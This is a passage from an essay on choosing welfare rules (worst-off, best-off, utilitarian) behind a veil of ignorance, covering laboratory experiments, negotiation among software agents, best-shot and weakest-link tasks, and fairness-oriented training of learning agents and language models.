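### The gambler

If a cautious person behind the veil can choose the worst-off rule, a gambler could choose the best-off rule. She would judge each society by its most desirable position and hope to occupy it. In Rawls's table she would take the second option because it offers the highest payoff, 14. She doesn't need to know the probabilities, since she is applying Hurwicz's rule with all the weight on the best result.

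Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues that words such as "prudent" and "conservative" make maximin sound like the proven strategy for sensible people, when the proof depends on assumptions built into the problem. The objection is fair. Rawls can say that the parties don't know whether they like risk, but then they can't rely on a dislike of it either.

Harsanyi's version makes the gambler's choice harder to defend. Suppose Pyramid gives one person in a thousand an income of 100 and everyone else 1, while Flat gives everyone 10. If she has an equal chance of being anyone, her expected income is about 1.1 under Pyramid and 10 under Flat. To prefer Pyramid, she must value income in a way that rises much faster than income itself. If utility is income raised to a power t, she prefers Pyramid only when t is about 3 or more, and at 3, doubling someone's income makes it eight times as valuable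 to them. If only one person in a million gets the 100, t must be at least about 6.

A chooser who followed the best-off rule literally would choose Pyramid whatever the size of the population. She would be making the traveller's mistake in reverse, by ignoring how unlikely she is to reach the top. Harsanyi also requires the chooser to use the preferences of the people whose places she might occupy, so she can't impose her own love of risk on them. If most of them value a secure income, she would choose Flat.

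Rawls rules the gambler out on different grounds. She is gambling with her liberties and her descendants' prospects, and she has to promise to accept the result. If she is one of the 999, she will spend her life supporting an order whose only merit is somebody else's success, and it is doubtful that she could promise this in good faith. The objection depends on what she stakes and for whom, so it would have little force if the prize were a holiday.

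Even a successful gambler would not justify Nietzsche's view. She accepts Pyramid because she might be at the top, whereas Nietzsche asks people to serve greatness when they know they will never share in it.

### What people choose

Researchers have run versions of the veil with real people and small sums of money. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked groups of five students to choose a principle for distributing income. Each group discussed four principles and had to agree unanimously. Its members then received income classes at random and payments to match. The four principles were:

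- maximise the lowest income, as Rawls's principle was interpreted for the experiment;
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average, with a guaranteed floor;
- maximise the average, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom.

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer bring together the results of a series of these experiments. About 78% of groups chose the floor, about 12% the plain average, 9% the limited gap and 1% the highest possible minimum. The floor was also the most popular choice in experiments that Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa (1991) ran in Poland, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to North American students.

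This is the mixed view that Rawls found hardest to answer. The students wanted to protect the worst-off, though only at a limited cost to everyone else. But they were not in Rawls's original position, because they knew their own characters, risked only a few dollars, and had no liberties at stake, only income. The results are evidence against the claim that people who face an ordinary risk naturally adopt maximin, but we can learn little from them about the choice of a constitution.

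Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues (2016), in *Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice and risky decisions*, had participants divide rewards among other people and choose gambles for themselves. Those who favoured the worst-off recipient tended to avoid risky gambles, and those who favoured the largest total tended to accept them. Whatever they chose, participants generally paid most attention to the worst possible outcomes in both tasks. This fits Harsanyi's suspicion that concern for the worst-off and aversion to risk are related. But participants who chose the largest total also looked at the minimum, so paying attention to it does not imply choosing to maximise it.

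Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, tried to separate attitudes to risk from concern for equality by comparing choices behind a veil with choices that involved the same risk but affected nobody else. Both men and women responded to the risk, but only the women also showed a concern for equality when another person's payoff was involved. A strong preference for raising the lowest payoff therefore need not imply an extreme fear of risk, at least among the women.

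The veil can also lead people to favour total welfare. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma. They then made more utilitarian choices about medical care, charitable donations and self-driving cars than participants who had not. Harsanyi's version of the veil specifies an equal chance, so he would have predicted roughly this result.

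Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, reported a result closer to Rawls's view. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members harvested trees in dense or sparse fields. The assistant could maximize the total harvest by concentrating on the dense fields, or it could help the worst-placed members. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-placed more often than those who knew it, and neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference. They also appealed to fairness more often, and when they later learned their positions, they were more likely than the others to stand by their first choice.

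This experiment comes close to testing the best-off rule but can't distinguish it from utilitarianism. Helping the dense fields raises the total and also gives more to those who already have most, so a utilitarian and a follower of the best-off rule would give the assistant the same instructions. To separate them, the experimenters would need an option that raised the largest harvest while reducing the total. The earlier group experiments didn't include the best-off rule among their four principles.

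One experiment did include leximax, a close relative of the Nietzschean rule. In *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding – or somebody else?*, Stefan Traub and colleagues (2005) had participants rank income distributions, sometimes as people who would receive one of the incomes and sometimes as outside umpires. Participants knew the probabilities in only some cases. The researchers compared the rankings with ten standards, including leximin and leximax. Both fitted poorly, while expected utility did much better. Kenneth Boulding's proposal, which combines a guaranteed floor with a concern for the average, was also among the most successful.

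## When each rule fits the task

Someone who sends a software agent to negotiate for her is behind a real veil of ignorance. She has to accept whatever the agent agrees to, and she may know little about its starting position. Endriss and Maudet therefore ask, as a practical version of Rawls's thought experiment, what principles you would want a society of agents to follow if one of them were yours. They think the answer depends on what the society is for. In their method, welfare engineering, the designer picks a social welfare function that suits the application, then designs the agents' rules for accepting or refusing deals so that the outcome scores high on that function.

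Endriss and Maudet give the example of an earth observation satellite that several owners funded together. Each owner's agent asks for images, and since every owner has paid, each should get a fair share, which favours the worst-off rule. In another example, a designer launches several agents at the same goal and needs at least one to reach it, "no matter what happens to the others". The best-off rule fits this case, although they concede that it may seem unethical in a human society.

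In *Resource Allocation in Egalitarian Agent Societies*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues give the Tour de France as an example of people following the best-off rule, since cyclists support whichever teammate has the best chance of winning the yellow jersey. For the worst-off rule, they describe lecturers whose agents share out courses, offices and tutorial helpers before term. The head of department wants the least happy lecturer to be as happy as possible, because the lecturers have to go on working together.

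### Bob and Mary

An example from Endriss and Maudet shows how much can depend on the purpose. Bob and Mary are dividing a bottle of wine and an empty glass. Bob values the glass at 3, the wine at 12 and the pair at 15. Mary values the glass at 5, the wine at 7 and the pair at 17, because each item is worth more to her with the other.

| Allocation | Bob | Mary | Highest | Lowest | Sum | Largest loss |
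|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary gets both | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| Bob gets the wine, Mary the glass | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Bob gets the glass, Mary the wine | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Bob gets both | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 17 |

The best-off rule gives Mary both items, and the worst-off rule gives Bob the wine and Mary the glass. The utilitarian rule ranks these allocations equally, since each adds up to 17. If Bob and Mary are programs whose utilities measure how useful their outputs will be to a user who will keep only the better one, Mary should have everything. If they are people who bought the items together, that allocation leaves Bob with nothing for his money.

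A designer who wants a compromise could use Lorenz dominance, which compares allocations by the utility of the poorest agent, then by the combined utility of the two poorest, and so on up to the whole group. One allocation dominates another if it is at least as good in every comparison and better in at least one. Giving Bob the wine and Mary the glass dominates giving Mary both, because the poorest agent has 5 instead of 0 and the total is the same. Lorenz dominance can therefore break a utilitarian tie in favor of the poorest.

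### Deals that agents can judge for themselves

An organiser who knew all these numbers could impose the best allocation. Endriss and Maudet want agents to reach it by trading, with each deal judged only by the agents who take part. For the worst-off rule, they propose that agents accept equitable deals, which raise the lowest utility among the participants. Suppose Bob starts with the glass and Mary with the wine, so that their utilities are (3, 7). They swap because this raises the lower utility from 3 to 5. They then refuse to give Mary both items, because Bob's utility would drop to 0.

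Accepting only Pigou–Dalton transfers would have prevented this swap, because it widens the gap between the two agents from 4 to 7.

In an elitist society, agents accept a deal if it raises the highest utility among the participants. Bob and Mary would make the same swap, because it raises the higher utility from 7 to 12. Bob would then hand Mary the wine, which raises it to 17. The two societies differ only on this second trade.

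*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* proves that any sequence of equitable deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest possible minimum. Each equitable deal improves the allocation by leximin, so the agents never return to an allocation they have left. Since there are only finitely many allocations, the trading must stop. It can't stop while another allocation has a higher minimum, because moving straight to that allocation would be an equitable deal, in which all the worst-off agents would take part and gain. The same argument works for elitist deals if we replace leximin with leximax.

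Agents who look only at their own deal can't tell whether it improves the group's score. In one example, three agents have utilities of (0, 6, 9.5), and the richest holds both of the available items. Giving one item to the poorest agent changes the utilities to (5, 6, 8.5). Giving the other to the middle agent then changes them to (5, 6.5, 8). This second deal is also equitable, but the group's minimum stays at 5. In an elitist society, two poor agents could spend time on a trade that doesn't benefit the best-off agent. To avoid such trades, every agent would have to announce its welfare before each deal.

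Some deals also need many participants. Suppose three agents sit in a circle, and each holds the one item that the next agent needs. Everyone has a utility of 0, and a three-way exchange would give everyone 1. No two of them can make an equitable deal, because at least one would still have 0. More generally, *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* proves that for any deal that doesn't split into independent parts, however complicated, there are utilities for which equitable trading can't reach the best minimum without that exact deal. In the circle, a single gift is enough for the best-off rule, since it raises the highest utility to 1.

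### When nobody knows who will succeed

When every agent's utility is known, the best-off rule amounts to obeying one agent. But a designer might launch several agents at one goal, instead of giving all the resources to the best of them, because the designer has to choose before knowing which agent will succeed.

Let u_i(a) now be uncertain. There are two ways to score an action by its best-off agent:

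- Highest expected utility: max_i E[u_i(a)]
- Expected highest utility: E[max_i u_i(a)]

The average of the highest utility is never lower than any one agent's average utility, because in every outcome the highest utility is at least as large as that agent's.

Suppose the designer can choose either one agent that succeeds with probability 0.6 or two agents that each succeed with probability 0.5. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The single agent has the higher first score, 0.6 to 0.5. But if the two agents succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.25, so the pair's expected highest utility is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the single agent. A designer who needs only one success should choose the pair, even though each of its members is less likely to succeed than the single agent.

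This advantage depends on the agents failing at different times. Two copies of the same program with the same information might always succeed or fail together, in which case the pair would succeed only half the time. The pair is better as long as the probability that both fail is below 0.4, which requires the correlation between their successes to be below 0.6. A slightly weaker agent can therefore be worth choosing because it works differently from the others.

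Variability is also valuable when only the best member's result counts. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (2015) studies how to choose a team in this case. Testing each candidate alone and picking those with the highest expected performance turns out to be a very poor method. Suppose steady candidates always score 5, while erratic ones score 40 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The steady candidates have the higher average, 5 to 4, but the best result from ten of them is still 5, while ten independent erratic candidates have an expected best result of about 26.

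Testing candidates individually can still work if the test measures their potential instead of their average performance. With a suitable test of this kind, the selected team's expected best result is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible team's, regardless of team size.

### Best shots and weakest links

Economists distinguish tasks by how individual efforts combine into a shared result. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compares the usual case, in which efforts add up, with two others. In a best-shot task, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people pursue one overwhelmingly important prize that any of them might win. In a weakest-link task, only the smallest contribution counts. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives Hirshleifer's example of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest point.

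If five independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.3, a best-shot task, which needs only one success, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A weakest-link task, which needs all five, succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. To raise that to 0.83, each attempt would have to succeed about 96% of the time. Unreliable attempts can therefore be good enough for a best-shot task, but in a weakest-link task one neglected part can ruin the work done on the others.

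Drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the best one is a best-shot task. The calculation of 0.83 applies if every answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. If the model instead has a 0.6 chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average for a single answer is still 0.3, but five answers include a correct one only about 49% of the time, because more attempts don't help with the problems it can't solve. Keeping the best answer also requires a way to recognise it. A program that checks proofs or runs tests on code can do this, but a user who picks one of the five at random does no better than with a single answer.

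So far the designer has controlled how hard the agents try. If agents instead choose their own effort and bear its cost, best-shot tasks are more vulnerable to free riding. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models agents who each weigh the cost of effort against their own benefit from a working shared system. Suppose four identical agents each gain 4 if the system works, effort costs 1 per unit, and an effective effort of x makes the system work with probability x/(1 + x).

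| | Effort when agents decide for themselves | Best effort for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | One agent contributes 1 unit, success 50% | One agent contributes 3 units, success 75% |
| Weakest link | At most 1 unit each, success 50% | 1 unit each, success 50% |

In the best-shot task, the agent who works stops at 1 unit because it ignores the benefit to the other three, who contribute nothing. In the weakest-link task, an agent who does less than the others also lowers its own result, so everyone may contribute the efficient amount. They might also all contribute nothing, since no agent gains by being the only one to work.

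Hirshleifer concludes that groups undersupply shared goods less in weakest-link tasks than in best-shot tasks. He uses this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly support the predicted pattern. A designer who owns all the agents can order them to try, but one who only sets rules for other people's agents may have to pay them for attempts that fail.

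In these tasks, the maximum and minimum apply to contributions, and everyone shares the result. So the fact that only the best contribution counts in a best-shot task is not a reason to favour whoever is best off. For example, a hospital could ask five laboratories to look for a treatment, use only the best result, and then give the treatment to the sickest patient first.

### Training agents to protect the worst-off

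Designers can also build concern for the worst-off into what an agent learns. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) does this with agents called RAWL·E. Four agents on a grid gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. Their health declines over time, and an agent dies if its health reaches zero. Each agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for outcomes such as finding food and surviving.

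A RAWL·E agent gets an extra reward of 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it passes up a chance to do so. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers reduced its rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. Both kinds of agent received 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. In one of two scenarios, each agent could gather only from its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. The researchers ran 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps, with these average results:

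| Measure | Standard agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Well-being here means how long an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. The RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. The worst-off agent's well-being rose by half, and the group's total rose too. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was very small.

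The experiment gives good evidence that a small reward can teach agents to look after the worst-off, but weaker evidence for the worst-off rule in particular, because the standard agents had no comparable reward for improving the group's welfare. A third group of agents, rewarded for raising total well-being, would show whether the gains came from attention to the worst-off or from attention to others in general. The RAWL·E agents also didn't follow the rule exclusively, since they were still rewarded for their own food and survival.

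*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) describes another way to make an agent consider others. The agent's reward includes an estimate of how well other people will be able to do after it has finished, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one example, a robot, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the robot tramples the flowers. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around them. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces Bob to walk around them too, because preventing Alice's 20-point loss now adds 200 points to the robot's reward instead of 20.

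This is a weighted sum, so the robot's treatment of Alice depends on the coefficient somebody has chosen for her. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a Rawlsian version in which the robot's extra reward depends on how the worst-off person would fare. They also consider a robot that is unsure what other people want and plans for the worst possibility. Such a robot in a kitchen would have to guard against every conceivable allergy, however improbable, much as Harsanyi's traveller would have to refuse every flight.

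### One policy for many people

Language models raise the same problem when people disagree about what makes a good answer. Developers often train a model by collecting people's judgements of sample answers, fitting a reward function to those judgements, and adjusting the model to earn a high reward. According to *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, most research on aligning models with human preferences still uses a single reward function.

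Suppose 90% of users rate a brief style 8 and a detailed style 6, while the other 10% rate them 2 and 5. The brief style has the higher average, 7.4 to 5.9. If the developer instead estimates a separate reward for each group and maximises the lowest, the detailed style wins, because its lowest group rating is 5 and the brief style's is 2. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) cites *MaxMin-RLHF* (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) as an example of this egalitarian approach, and mentions other approaches that use the product of the rewards or alpha-fairness.

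The result depends on how the developer divides users into groups. A very small group that dislikes every style could determine the choice for everyone, like the agent who can barely be helped. The conflict disappears if the model can tell the groups apart and answer each group in its preferred style, which gives ratings of 8 and 5. The worst-off rule is therefore most relevant to behaviour that has to be the same for everyone.

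Kim and colleagues compute a portfolio of policies instead of choosing a welfare function in advance. A portfolio is a small set that includes a nearly optimal policy for every power mean from the minimum to the ordinary average. In the first section's table, S alone achieves at least 75% of the best possible score across this range. Its lowest utility is 3 when the best available is 4, and its sum is 16 when the best is 17. Adding R raises the guarantee to 94%. The best-off rule's choice, P, doesn't appear because the range stops at the average.

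Their algorithm starts near the minimum and moves up the scale. With twelve stakeholders and a target of 90%, the policy that is best at a power of about −23.6 also meets the target at every lower power, because at −23.6 a policy's score is at most 1/0.9 times its lowest reward. The algorithm keeps each policy for as long as it can guarantee the target, then computes a new one. The bound on the number of policies needed depends on the target and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but it doesn't grow with the number of stakeholders.

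The researchers tested the method on three problems. In a simulated disaster, a planner divided aid among twelve clusters of neighbourhoods. One policy achieved 71% of the optimum at the worst point on the scale, two achieved 90%, and four achieved 99.8%, while four policies picked at random achieved 61%. The second problem used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and has health workers call a limited number of them each week. A single policy achieved 92% on this problem. In the third, a simulated taxi service, three policies achieved 97%.

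A portfolio lets the charity's staff compare how policies would affect mothers of different ages and levels of education, which is probably easier than choosing an abstract power. But the guarantee applies only to the overall score, not to each group. Two policies with similar scores may help different people, so somebody still has to choose between them.

The staff must also decide whether to average before applying the welfare function (ex ante) or after (ex post). Kim and colleagues recommend the ex ante version for policies that run many times, so that rewards accumulate, and the ex post version when the result of a single run matters most. They used the ex post version for the taxi problem and the ex ante version for the other two problems.

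### Tests for choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends mainly on whether the agents are instruments or beneficiaries. If five programs search for the same proof and nobody cares how any of them fares, four failures waste only the resources they used. The satellite agents are also instruments, but each works for a different owner, and the owners are beneficiaries. A designer should therefore check whose welfare an agent's utility represents before applying the best-off rule.

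The designer also needs to know how the agents' results combine. The expected maximum suits a task in which one success is enough, the minimum suits one in which every part must work, and the sum suits one in which each success adds its own value. The same activity can belong to more than one category. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues discuss a team of agents that patrol different parts of a territory in *Welfare Engineering in Practice*. The utilitarian score measures the team's average performance, and the worst-off score measures its worst member's performance. The average is a reasonable measure if fires break out at random, but the minimum is better if an intruder can look for the least guarded place.

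Losses matter less if the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose Mary valued the wine and glass together at 20 instead of 17, and that utility could be transferred as money. If Bob had the wine and Mary the glass, she could take the wine and pay him 13. Bob's utility would rise from 12 to 13 and Mary's from 5 to 7. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* proves that, with payments, self-interested deals can lead to the highest possible sum. But Mary's ability to compensate Bob doesn't help him unless she actually pays.

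People can also make up for a loss if they take part again and have another chance to win. Chevaleyre and colleagues contrast the satellite, whose owners repeatedly share out new images, with the US government's one-time sale of spectrum licences. They add that a service owner who takes a share of users' gains has a reason to maximise the sum of those gains, while one who charges a membership fee has a reason to treat everyone well enough that they come back. Endriss and Maudet's *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering* likewise suggests the worst-off rule for a service that must meet the minimal needs of many customers.

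Even a best-shot task needs limits if a loss can't be repaired. Suppose each of five attempts has a 30% chance of success and an independent 2% chance of doing permanent damage. Running all five instead of one raises the chance of success from 30% to 83% and the chance of damage from 2% to almost 10%. The expected maximum alone is the wrong score here because it counts only the best attempt, while the damage depends on the worst.

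Finally, the rule has to match the comparisons that the designer can make. Comparing utilities is easiest when all the agents serve one user, because their utilities can measure progress towards the same goal. It is harder when the agents belong to different people. Pareto efficiency doesn't require comparing utilities between agents, and Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that envy-freeness, which requires that no agent would rather have another's items, doesn't either. Neither standard narrows the choice for Bob and Mary. All four allocations are Pareto efficient, and none is envy-free, because both prefer the wine to the glass and whoever goes without the wine envies the other. A designer who can compare gains in welfare but not levels can use the worst-loss rule, but it ties the two allocations that give Bob and Mary one item each.

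When the tests favor different rules, a designer can combine them, for example by setting a minimum for every beneficiary and applying the best-off rule to the allocations that meet it. If Bob and Mary must each get at least 3, neither can take both items, and the best-off rule gives Bob the wine and Mary the glass, just as the worst-off rule does. A minimum of 6 would rule out every allocation, so the designer has to know which minimums are feasible before promising one.
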